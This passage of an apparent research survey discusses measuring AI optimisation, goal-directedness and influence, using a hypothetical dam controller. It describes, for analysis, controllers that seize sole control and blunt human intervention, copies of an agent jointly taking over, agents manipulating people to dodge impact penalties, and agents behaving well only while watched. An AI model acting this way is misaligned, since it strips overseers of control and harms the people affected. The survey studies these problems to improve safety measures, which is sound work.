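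A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a measure of almost this form, which counts how many standard deviations an action gains over the default. Opening the gate scores 3 against the idle controller, 1.73 against a uniform count and 0.47 against the human operator. The measure is undefined if the default outcome is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero. The same comment also suggests a scale from 0 for the default to 1 for the best possible result. Opening the gate scores 1 on this scale against all three defaults, so the score no longer shows how much difference the controller made.

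Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the condition about mixtures. His measure is the smallest change to the default distribution, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would make expected utility at least as high as the agent made it. An agent gets no credit for disruption that its goal did not require. Under the formula as written in the follow-up, a guaranteed dry town is infinitely far from any default that allows another outcome. The default matters as much as before. If opening the gate worked 99% of the time, it would score 5.5 bits against the idle controller, 4.2 against a uniform count and 0.5 against the human operator.

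### Believing that no optimiser is present

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to using probabilities at all. If someone understands an agent's inner workings, its success no longer surprises them. It seems odd that learning how an algorithm works, or having written it, should make its output less optimised.

Altair replied that the probabilities should leave out this knowledge and be what one would believe assuming no optimiser is present. An engineer who has read the dam controller's code may be certain that the town will stay dry, but can still calculate that the chance would be 0.1 if the controller did nothing, so the score stays at 3.32 bits.

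Baker wasn't satisfied, because he wanted a definition that describes something in the world, as a definition of an atom does. Altair defined optimisation as the movement of a system's state up an ordering. He treated the number of bits only as a measure of how much optimisation occurred, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

Another reply used a robot that tidies a room. If its builder thinks the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, then tidying it scores 11 bits. The score rises if the builder becomes surer that the room would have stayed messy, but not if the builder just learns more about the robot. Anyone who distrusts imaginary worlds could run an experiment by preparing the same messy room twice and putting the robot in it only once.

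This answers Baker's worry about knowledge, at least for robots and rooms, but not a commenter's objection that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good measure should reflect that. But to assign the right probability to getting a taco in the desert, you must already know how hard it is to get one there, which is close to what the measure was meant to quantify.

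In *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to optimisation from March 2023, Altair accepts that there is often no single objective choice of default distribution. He imagines space probes that land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. If we know about the crater, we expect this. It is surprising only compared with the other landscapes the clouds might have hidden. For a rocket returning from that planet to Earth, the default could assign equal probability to every position in the surrounding space, every outcome that releases the same energy from the fuel, or every orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. Each successive option assumes more about the rocket and leaves less of its success to count as optimisation.

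At the dam, "no optimiser is present" is ambiguous because the human operator is also an optimiser. Taken literally, the phrase rules out the world in which the operator is on shift, so the controller gets full credit for keeping the town dry, even though a person would probably have done so anyway. Removing only the controller puts the operator back on shift and cuts the credit to 0.29 bits. The idle controller and the absent controller are different defaults, and Altair's reply doesn't settle which to use.

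*Draft* also separates the score of a single state from the change in score between two states, called *relative optimisation*. This change uses the starting state as a second baseline, so an agent gets no credit for a good state it started in. But the town was already dry when the staff switched the controller on, so with the idle default, opening the gate to prevent a flood scores 0 bits, and a flood scores −3.32.

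The agent's preferences need a reference of their own. *Defining optimization* notes that whatever a system did can be declared its exact target. A coin that produces a jumbled sequence over 30 flips has hit a one-in-a-billion target for anyone who wanted that sequence. *Measuring Optimization Power* requires that describing an agent's preferences and capability should shorten the total description of what happens, including the description of the agent. The coin fails this test because stating its "preference" takes as long as listing the flips.

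A high score doesn't prove that an optimiser is present, even when the preferences are known. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared treating it as proof to a familiar mistake in statistics. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising without one. Judging whether an optimiser is present therefore requires a second distribution, over the outcomes expected if there were one.

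### Returning to the target after a disturbance

In 2020, Flint defined an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed. This definition doesn't require imagining the agent's absence. The system includes everything involved. When builders are working on a house, for example, it includes the builders, their tools and the half-finished house. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day.

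A program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate is also an optimising system, because it will still reach the right answer if somebody overwrites the estimate halfway through. Several billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in a small region, but it doesn't qualify either, because the water stays where it was and a drop that gets out doesn't return.

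This test can separate the two controllers that optimisation power treats alike. If somebody shuts the gate after the controller has opened it, the town may flood if the controller could act only once. A controller that has sole control of the dam and aims to keep the town dry can open the gate again. The takeover therefore makes the outcome more robust, partly by making human intervention less effective. To detect this, the test needs to include human intervention among its disturbances, because one that tried only heavy rain and power cuts might find no difference between the controllers.

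Flint's definition needs a reference set of starting states and disturbances in place of a default distribution, and some way to compare the sizes of the basin and the target. One critic pointed out that anyone can add useless variables to the description of a system and have the system reset them to zero. Each added variable enlarges the basin but not the target, so a trivial program can look like an extremely powerful optimiser.

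The definition also includes many unimpressive systems, such as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring", because people usually care about optimisation that is surprising. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, and a robot that can lift the ball over obstacles makes the system robust to more disturbances than gravity does. But whether a system's behaviour is surprising depends on what one expected by default, so this distinction brings back the question of a baseline.

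### Random behaviour as the zero point

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, look at an agent's choices instead of the outcome. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, calculates how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random:

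1. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies represent agents with the same goal and different levels of skill.
2. Choose the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

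In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its moves has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms; in bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1.

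The score doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities, because the method tries every level of skill and so compensates for any rescaling. It is zero if the system cannot affect the goal. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the fleeing mouse a negative score instead.

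Because the zero point is random behaviour, doing nothing can score very highly. Suppose the dam controller can wait, open the gate, or take over and keep the town dry, and the goal is a dry town. A controller that always opens the gate scores 0.58 bits, because the goal narrows the prediction from three actions to two but doesn't determine which of the two the controller will choose. Always taking over scores the same. A controller that always waits scores 1.58 bits, the maximum, because waiting is the only action that an agent trying to avoid a dry town would choose. The signed version gives this controller −1.58, and an impact measure with an idle baseline would give it zero.

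A uniform distribution over actions also depends on how the actions are listed. If the gate has nine settings and each keeps the town dry, a controller that always uses the same setting scores only 0.14 bits, because ten of the eleven actions now serve the goal equally well.

MacDermott and colleagues saw a related effect in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal while gusts of wind push it about. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, optimal behaviour scored lower because more policies did well, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was deliberately pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be pursuing only those.

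The search for a goal has to exclude some candidates. If goals may refer to the system's own actions, every predictable system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The score may also be misleadingly low if the list of variables omits what the system is pursuing, and it applies only to situations in which someone observed the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to take that last limit seriously, since an AI with the wrong goals may behave well as long as good behaviour serves them.

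Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, keep random behaviour as the zero point but add an upper reference. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance)/(best performance given the agent's capabilities − random performance)

An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities, however weak they are, and less if it doesn't. To estimate those capabilities, the researchers tested language models on parts of a task separately. For example, a model could measure a block's height as often as it liked, with a random error each time. The researchers then simulated how well the model would build the tallest two-block tower if it measured as carefully as it had in that test. Most of the models, which were current in spring 2025, did worse than the simulation when they built the tower, often because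 they took fewer measurements.

If the dam controller chooses at random among its three actions, the town stays dry 70% of the time. Opening the gate scores 1 and waiting scores (0.1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = −2. Taking over to keep the town dry also scores 1, so the second reference point still doesn't distinguish a controller that uses its abilities fully from one that uses them to seize control.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the measure gives every behaviour a score of 0. But 0 is also the highest score available there, so it cannot show whether the mouse wants cheese. They also ask how one would tell a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or wants to stop being hungry.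 In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and the model already contains somebody's choice of goals, actions and surroundings. This describes the dam's scores too. Each is correct for its model, but the default determined whether flooding a town counted as 0.15 bits or 2.47, so a score reported without its default is incomplete.

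## What does "the agent does nothing" mean when the agent is part of the world?

Many of the defaults so far are versions of a world in which the agent does nothing. In a gridworld this is easy to arrange, because the programmer includes a no-op among the agent's moves. A real controller is a machine in the same valley as the dam, and people can study it and react to it, so it is less clear what doing nothing would mean.

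*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. The game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, so he can find out what would happen if he pressed nothing by giving the function a different input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no such function, because her choice is a fact about that world and she makes only one choice. An *embedded agent* like Emmy has no clearly defined inputs and outputs. It is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about itself.

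Much of the theory assumes Alexei's situation. AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner, considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. For AIXI, a no-op is just another input to the environment. But in an accurate description of an embedded agent, the action would arise from what transistors do and would not be a basic entity, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out. Removing the action therefore requires deciding which transistors to change and what else changes with them.

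The dam's controller still has physical effects when its action is "wait". It draws power, its motor holds the gate shut, and the staff read its log and conclude that all is well.

### Four readings of inaction

"The controller does nothing" can mean at least four things:

- *Idle once*: the controller waits this time instead of doing what it did, and everything up to that moment stays the same.
- *Always idle*: the controller runs a different program, one that never acts.
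- *Never installed*: nobody built the controller or put it in the dam.
- *Replaced*: the controller is absent, and whatever people would have used instead is in its place.

Under both readings of "idle", the town has a 0.1 chance of staying dry, compared with 0.82 if nobody had installed the controller. Installing it lowers the chance by 0.72, even if it then does nothing, because the human operator was sent home when it was installed. A comparison with an always-idle controller does not capture this effect, because the operator is at home in both cases.

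The last two readings coincide if the operator would have stayed on. But suppose the staff had already decided to automate the dam and, without this agent, would have bought a rival machine that opens the gate 95% of the time and waits the other 5%. The town would then have stayed dry with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955.

An AI's absence is hard to imagine without also imagining a replacement. Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline a world where the AI's start signal failed. They acknowledge in a footnote that people would then probably try to turn the AI on again. The baseline for an AI that started at noon might therefore contain the same AI starting at 12:05, and an enormous effect would look like a short delay. They suggest that one could make the AI ignore later attempts, but leave the details for other work.

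The discussion under Turner's post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* raises a similar problem. If the agent did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another, though we tend to imagine them forgetting about advanced AI. If the next design also calculates what would happen if it did nothing, the first agent's baseline contains an agent working out its own baseline, and it is unclear where this ends.

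### A crew that forecasts the controller

Being idle once and always being idle have the same effect on the water, but they can affect people differently. Suppose 1,000 people live in the town. The evening before the staff switch the controller on, an emergency crew reads its program and correctly forecasts what it will do. The crew evacuates the town only if it forecasts that the controller will wait.

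The actual controller opens the gate. The crew foresees this and leaves everyone at home, and the town stays dry. In the table, the crew can forecast only this controller, so it doesn't evacuate anyone if a human operator or the rival machine is in charge.

| | Chance of a dry town | Does the crew evacuate? | Average number of people caught in a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens: the controller opens the gate | 1 | No | 0 |
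| Idle once | 0.1 | No | 900 |
| Always idle | 0.1 | Yes | 0 |
| Never installed | 0.82 | No | 180 |
| Replaced by the rival machine | 0.955 | No | 45 |

If only the single action changes, the crew has already made its forecast, and the people are still in town when the water arrives. If the program changes, the forecast changes too, and the town is empty when the water arrives. Opening the gate therefore saved either 900 people on average or none, depending on which kind of inaction is the baseline. Both figures are correct, but the 900 people were in danger only because the crew had relied on the controller, which matters if we want to reward it for saving lives.

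None of the three standard baselines for impact measures captures the always-idle reading here. Even the inaction baseline starts only when the agent is switched on, after the crew has read its program. This makes no difference in a gridworld, because nobody reads the agent's program.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the distinction exact with a causal diagram that has separate nodes for an agent's decision and the *decision rule* that determines it. A forecast of the decision depends on the rule. Setting the decision directly cuts its link to the rule and doesn't affect the forecast, whereas setting the rule changes both the decision and the forecast.

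They apply this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. If you calculate the effect of changing only your action, taking both boxes is always worth a thousand dollars more. If you instead calculate the effect of changing your decision rule, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

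*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) goes further and changes a logical fact, the output of the agent's decision function, wherever that function runs. This matters most when the agent has copies. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody knows, even in principle, how to learn the effects of such a change from observation and experiment.

Forecasts can also make a problem contradictory. Suppose the controller can hear the evacuation sirens and opens the gate if and only if they sound. If the crew forecasts that the controller will wait, the sirens sound and the controller opens the gate. If the crew forecasts that it will open the gate, there are no sirens and the controller waits. Either forecast is wrong, so we can't just assume that the crew forecasts accurately. MacDermott and colleagues resolve such cases by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to one specific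 observation. The crew can correctly forecast that the controller would wait if it heard no sirens. The crew therefore evacuates the town, and the controller hears the sirens and opens the gate.

An idle-once baseline also has to specify who knows about the imagined change. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes changes made before agents choose their policies from changes made afterwards, when nobody can adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to cases in which each agent knows about some changes but not others. If the crew learns in time that the controller will be idle this once, the crew can evacuate the town, and the average number of people caught falls from 900 to 0.

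### Agents that can prove what they will do

So far, someone outside the dam has imagined what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent that calculates its own baseline has a further problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and that of its small universe. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

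This agent takes the five if it has enough time to search. The argument for this uses the statement P, "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent eventually finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent does get 5.
3. The second half is also true. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
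4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
5. Löb's theorem says that whenever a logical system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and the agent finds it.

The agent turns down ten dollars because it has proved that taking them would give it nothing, and the proof is valid only because the agent turns them down. Thinking for longer does not help. Searching for the shortest proofs first works in this tiny universe, but in a universe that is harder to predict, an absurd proof like this one may be the shortest.

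Conditional probabilities are also undefined for actions the agent is certain it won't take. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, which gives 0/0 for these actions. A dam controller that is certain it will open the gate therefore can't use this formula to calculate what would happen if it waited. In the logic above, "if I wait, the farmland floods" and "if I wait, the town stays dry" are both true, so its baseline could contain either.

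An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own action can calculate what would happen if it did nothing, but the answer can still be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects disaster on the right because it would have to be insane to go there. Similarly, if the dam controller waits only when lightning has damaged it, the world in which it waits contains a broken controller, which might also drain the reservoir. Compared with that world, opening the gate would seem to prevent more harm than it does.

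Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might still hire an agent that steals only as a rare experiment, but would not hire one that steals habitually. The agent therefore learns the effects of an unexpected theft without learning the effects of being a thief. The dam controller would make the same mistake with the crew. Its rare experimental waits would surprise people at home, so it would learn the figure of 900 for idle once but never the 0 for always idle.

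The staff can avoid these troubles by simulating the dam with a different program in the controller's place. Demski and Garrabrant observe that swapping agents this way requires someone to have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". This is a reason to calculate an impact penalty's baseline outside the agent where possible.

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way of moving AIXI into its environment, which is to let one probability distribution predict both its actions and its observations. Their version, *joint AIXI*, treats its own action as evidence, giving more weight to hypotheses about the world that predicted the action. Supposing a different action therefore changes what the agent believes about everything else. If the dam controller were built like this and had mostly waited on calm nights, supposing that it waits tonight would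 make it think a calm night more likely, and so expect a drier town.

They also prove that joint AIXI's model can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever cause the failure. Rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic environments. They are more hopeful about a version of AIXI whose possible environments include agents as powerful as itself, but that version still assumes unlimited computing power.

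### Changing the mechanism

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by experiment, rather than assuming that somebody has already picked them out. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

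The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The position of the cheese in one trial is an *object-level variable*, and the rule that sets the odds is its *mechanism*. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left once, after the mouse has learned to go right, the mouse still goes right. If the experimenter changes the odds for all trials so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse learns to go left. This response to a changed mechanism identifies the mouse's move as a decision.

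To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter cuts links between variables. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to changes in how slippery the ice is. This shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

These experiments give two of the readings a practical meaning. Making the controller idle once is an object-level intervention, and making it always idle is a mechanism intervention. They also raise the question of what counts as the agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent on this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most trained policies, which no longer adapt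 after training.

The controller at the dam is probably like the thermostat. If the agent also includes the staff who trained and installed the controller, then "the agent does nothing" means that they never trained or installed it, and the operator is still on shift. The choice of what counts as the agent can therefore determine whether the result is 0.1 or 0.82.

The results also depend on which variables are in the model. If the experimenter leaves out what an agent ultimately wants, the method labels the causes of that variable as the goal instead. A model of the dam without the crew's forecast cannot distinguish being idle once from always being idle. In their work on goal-directedness, MacDermott and colleagues add that the method can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables but none in essentially the same model without them.

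Such omissions can affect safety judgements. Earlier researchers had proposed a recommender system that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, and concluded that it would have no incentive to influence people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model comes from. If the designers trained it on how users had reacted to past recommendations, a change in how content sways people changes the model, and therefore the system's recommendations. The original diagram did not show which kind of model the designers had used.

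### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the dependence is general. In their view, whether a system has agency can only be judged relative to a *reference frame*, which consists of four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- a way of telling whether the system is the source of its own actions, such as a choice of causal variables;
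- a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful;
- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

In their examples, the boundary around a person using a stick can include the stick or not. For a program that acts through a neural network, the boundary can enclose the whole network or only the last few layers. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

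The boundary between the agent and the world matters most for defining a baseline. If the controller is only its software, doing nothing means sending the gate motor no instructions, and the motor does whatever it does without them. If the controller includes the motor, whoever defines the baseline has to decide whether doing nothing means holding the gate still or releasing it.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or give a formal proof, and they have no rule for choosing between frames, although they mention predictive usefulness as a candidate. Their examples show that several frames are possible, but not that the choice between them is arbitrary. The staff, for example, have a practical reason to draw the boundary around whatever they can switch off. Speed also depends on the frame, but physicists measure it without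 difficulty because they know how to convert it between frames. Nobody has a similar rule for converting an influence score when the boundary moves.

### When other people react

Drawing a boundary around the agent also makes other people part of the environment. If a measure treats them like any other physical process, it counts everything they do in response to the agent as the agent's effect. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if this gives it an incentive to interfere with what other people do.

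Turner's remedy changes what people do in the baseline. In the naive baseline, the machine does nothing and the human acts accordingly. Turner keeps the machine inactive but has the human act as if the machine had carried out its plan. The human's free choices are then the same in the baseline as in the world where the machine carries out its plan, so they cancel out when the two are compared.

This changes how many people the flood catches in the dam baseline. In the naive baseline, the crew responds to a controller that does nothing, so it evacuates the town and the flood catches nobody. In Turner's version, the crew acts as if the controller were going to open the gate, so it leaves 1,000 people at home and the flood catches 900 on average. Cancelling out people's reactions means holding the crew's forecast fixed, as in the idle-once reading. A measure that excludes the crew's trust from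 the controller's influence therefore counts the controller as rescuing people who were at home because the crew trusted it.

The remedy also fails when the machine makes a human choice possible. Suppose M pushes a vase to within H's reach and H breaks it. In the baseline, H tries to break the vase but can't reach it, so M is penalised for H's decision. Turner's final version makes stepwise comparisons with inaction rollouts, and counts only effects that also occur in the actual outcome. A machine that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it is therefore not penalised for the break that would have happened if it had stopped halfway.

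This version no longer penalises M for what H does, so M can avoid penalties by getting H to do what M would be penalised for doing. Turner sees this as a basic trade-off, since counting all human reactions as the machine's effects gives it an incentive to keep people from acting, while counting none of them means assuming that people can't be manipulated. Turner knew of no way to avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable when distinguishing a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it.

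A commenter doubted that the first half of the trade-off is so bad, arguing that freezing people in place is a very large effect, so penalising the agent for human reactions might instead teach it to avoid undue influence. That seems plausible when the baseline contains people living normally, but not when the baseline is the starting state, which led the agent to interfere in the sushi test.

### Scrambling instead of stopping

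A baseline doesn't have to involve inaction. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, leave a system running but destroy the information it has about its surroundings. They then measure how much worse it does at maintaining its own existence.

Let X be the system and Y its environment. At the start, their states have a joint distribution p(x, y), which includes any correlation between them. Scrambling replaces it with

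p(x) · p(y)

so that each part is as likely as before to be in any given state, but neither carries information about the other. Both versions then run under the same physical laws until a chosen time. The *viability* of the system is a number for how well it has held together, for which they use the negative of its entropy. The loss of viability is

V(actual) − V(scrambled)

A rock loses almost nothing if someone moves it to another field, because it will last a year in either. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air will also last the next hour. But a bird that has hidden food in one forest is likely to starve if it is moved to another, so its viability depends on what it knows.

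Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that has to find food in one of five places. It starts in the middle one, knows where the food is, and can eat from one place away. Its knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and scrambling all of it lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits. Only 1.37 of the 2.32 bits matter, because the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places and doesn't need to tell them apart. The loss can also be negative, as it is for an agent that knows where the food is and moves away from it, which does better without the knowledge.

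This comparison needs no list of actions or no-op, but the researcher still has to choose a boundary, a timescale, a starting distribution and a definition of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that give the highest score, which might identify agents automatically. They leave this for later work.

It has two larger gaps as a measure of influence. Viability concerns the system itself, so a controller in a safe concrete tower would score close to zero even if it flooded the town. One could track the town's survival instead, but the measure would still compare the controller with one that acts on the wrong information. A controller that takes over the dam whatever its sensors show would also take over in the scrambled world, so the difference would be zero.

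### Testing the readings

A usable baseline should be well defined, possible to calculate, and independent of what the agent chooses to do. None of the candidates meets all three conditions without further decisions.

| Reference | What someone has to specify | What the calculation needs | Independent of the agent's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle once | A no-op, and who knows about it | A model of what follows one no-op | No, because it starts from the results of the agent's earlier actions |
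| Always idle | A program that counts as idle, and who can read it | A model of everyone who reacts to the program | Yes |
| Never installed | Why nobody installed it, and from what date | A model of what people would have done without it | Yes |
| Replaced | The replacement | A model of the replacement and of how people react to it | Only if the agent cannot affect which alternatives exist |
| Scrambled | A boundary, timescale, starting distribution and viability function | A model of the agent and its surroundings together | No, because the scrambled agent still follows its own policy |

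Experiments can supply some of the missing models. MacDermott and colleagues describe randomised trials in which an outsider assigns actions to similar agents in a way no predictor could foresee. At the dam, this would estimate the idle-once result. Assigning decision rules instead, and letting crews read them, would estimate the always-idle result. A company with 200 similar dams could measure the never-installed baseline directly by installing its controller in a random half and comparing the two groups. The first two trials would deliberately leave towns to flood, so the company would have to run them in simulation.

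*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) explains that an analyst with a simulator can reset the system, change one thing and run it again, while an analyst without one has to rely on knowledge of a population of similar agents. With neither a simulator nor a suitable population, the analyst can't make any meaningful claim about what the agent would have done. The first AI system of its kind has no such population, and a simulation of its absence would have to predict what a whole society would have done without it. So although the never-installed baseline is the hardest one for the agent to influence, estimating it for such a system is especially difficult.

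## How is influence divided when several agents or copies act?

A baseline that removes one agent leaves the others in place, and they may bring about the same result. Suppose the dam has three copies of the controller on separate machines, any one of which can take over the dam. All three try, and the takeover succeeds. Each copy scores 0 because the other two would still have taken over without it, even though there would have been no takeover if all three had been absent.

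A result is *overdetermined* when it has several sufficient causes. Comparing the outcome with and without each copy undercounts influence in that case, but overcounts it when a takeover needs all three copies. Removing any one copy would have prevented the takeover, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to 3 for a single takeover.

Overdetermined results also occur in teams of language-model agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a case in which three agents answered a medical question. The marking scheme gave 7 points for recognising that ulcers from the North African desert may indicate cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic skin disease. Two agents recognised this. If either were removed, the other's answer would still have earned the points, so removing agents one at a time gives no agent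 credit for the diagnosis.

### The Shapley value

The standard remedy is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. It adds the agents one at a time, credits each with the change it makes when added, and averages each agent's credit over every possible order. Three copies can be added in six orders. The first copy added makes the takeover possible and gets 1, and the later ones get 0. Each copy comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

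In general, agent i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)!/n!] · [v(C and i) − v(C)]

where n is the number of agents, C runs over every group of the other agents, and v(C) is the result when only the members of C act. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i.

This is the only formula under which the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that never makes a difference gets 0, and an agent's shares in two separate tasks add up to its share in both together. According to *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), removing one agent at a time meets all of these conditions except the first.

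The copies also get a Shapley value of 1/3 each if a takeover needs two or all three of them. The staff therefore can't tell from a Shapley value whether shutting down one machine would have prevented the takeover.

The shares depend on which agents are listed in the calculation. Suppose one company runs one copy, another runs nine, and any copy can take over. The first company's share is 1/10 if the list contains copies and 1/2 if it contains companies. Adding an agent can also change the shares. Suppose the original three copies can act only if the staff install them. If the staff are added to the list, they make the difference whenever they arrive after at least one copy, so they get 3/4 and each copy gets 1/12.

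*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* shows how much the list of agents can matter in real data. It divided a measure of a topic's popularity among 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky, and the tenth of users with the most followers received 24%. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, which is how small simulations often choose their agents, the same group received 48%. The paper adds that a large share does not indicate what would have happened without those users.

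The formula also requires a result for every subset of agents, including subsets that never acted alone. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) had to supply these missing results to divide the blame for events such as market crashes among the individual actions of language-model agents in simulated economies, stock markets and social networks. Four agents acting five times each produce 20 actions and over a million subsets of actions, but 1,000 random samples gave shares very close to the exact ones.

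Tang and colleagues removed an action by replacing it with one that experts had marked as safe and running the simulation from there. Each share therefore depends on what the experts considered safe. At the dam, they would have to decide whether the safe action is to wait, which usually floods the town, or to open the gate. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) makes explicit that the shares add up to the actual result minus the result with every action replaced, so they leave out any harm that the replacements would also have caused.

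Jiang and colleagues also point out that removing a language-model agent changes what the others read, and so what they write. Their method avoids reruns by using the record of a single run to trace whose statements support the final answer. But this measures what each agent contributed, which can differ greatly from what it could have done. In one team, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work, so the method gave it a very low share. When the researchers deliberately disrupted that agent, the team's score dropped sharply.

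The Shapley value can also divide the effect of a single action among the agents who react to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) measures how much of the effect passes through a particular group by letting that group respond to a changed action while holding everyone else to what they actually did. At the dam, this could isolate the part of the controller's effect that passes through the emergency crew.

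### When one vote decides

Researchers have studied this problem longest in voting. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the first scientific measure of voting power to L. S. Penrose in 1946. John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s, and it is usually called the *Banzhaf measure*. It is the probability that the other votes split in a way that lets one person's vote decide the outcome.

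In a committee of three that decides by majority, your vote decides the outcome only if the other two members disagree. If each of them votes by tossing a fair coin, they disagree with probability 0.5. If each independently votes yes with probability 0.9, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If they always vote the same way, your vote never decides the outcome. The three cases differ only in the default distribution over the other members' votes.

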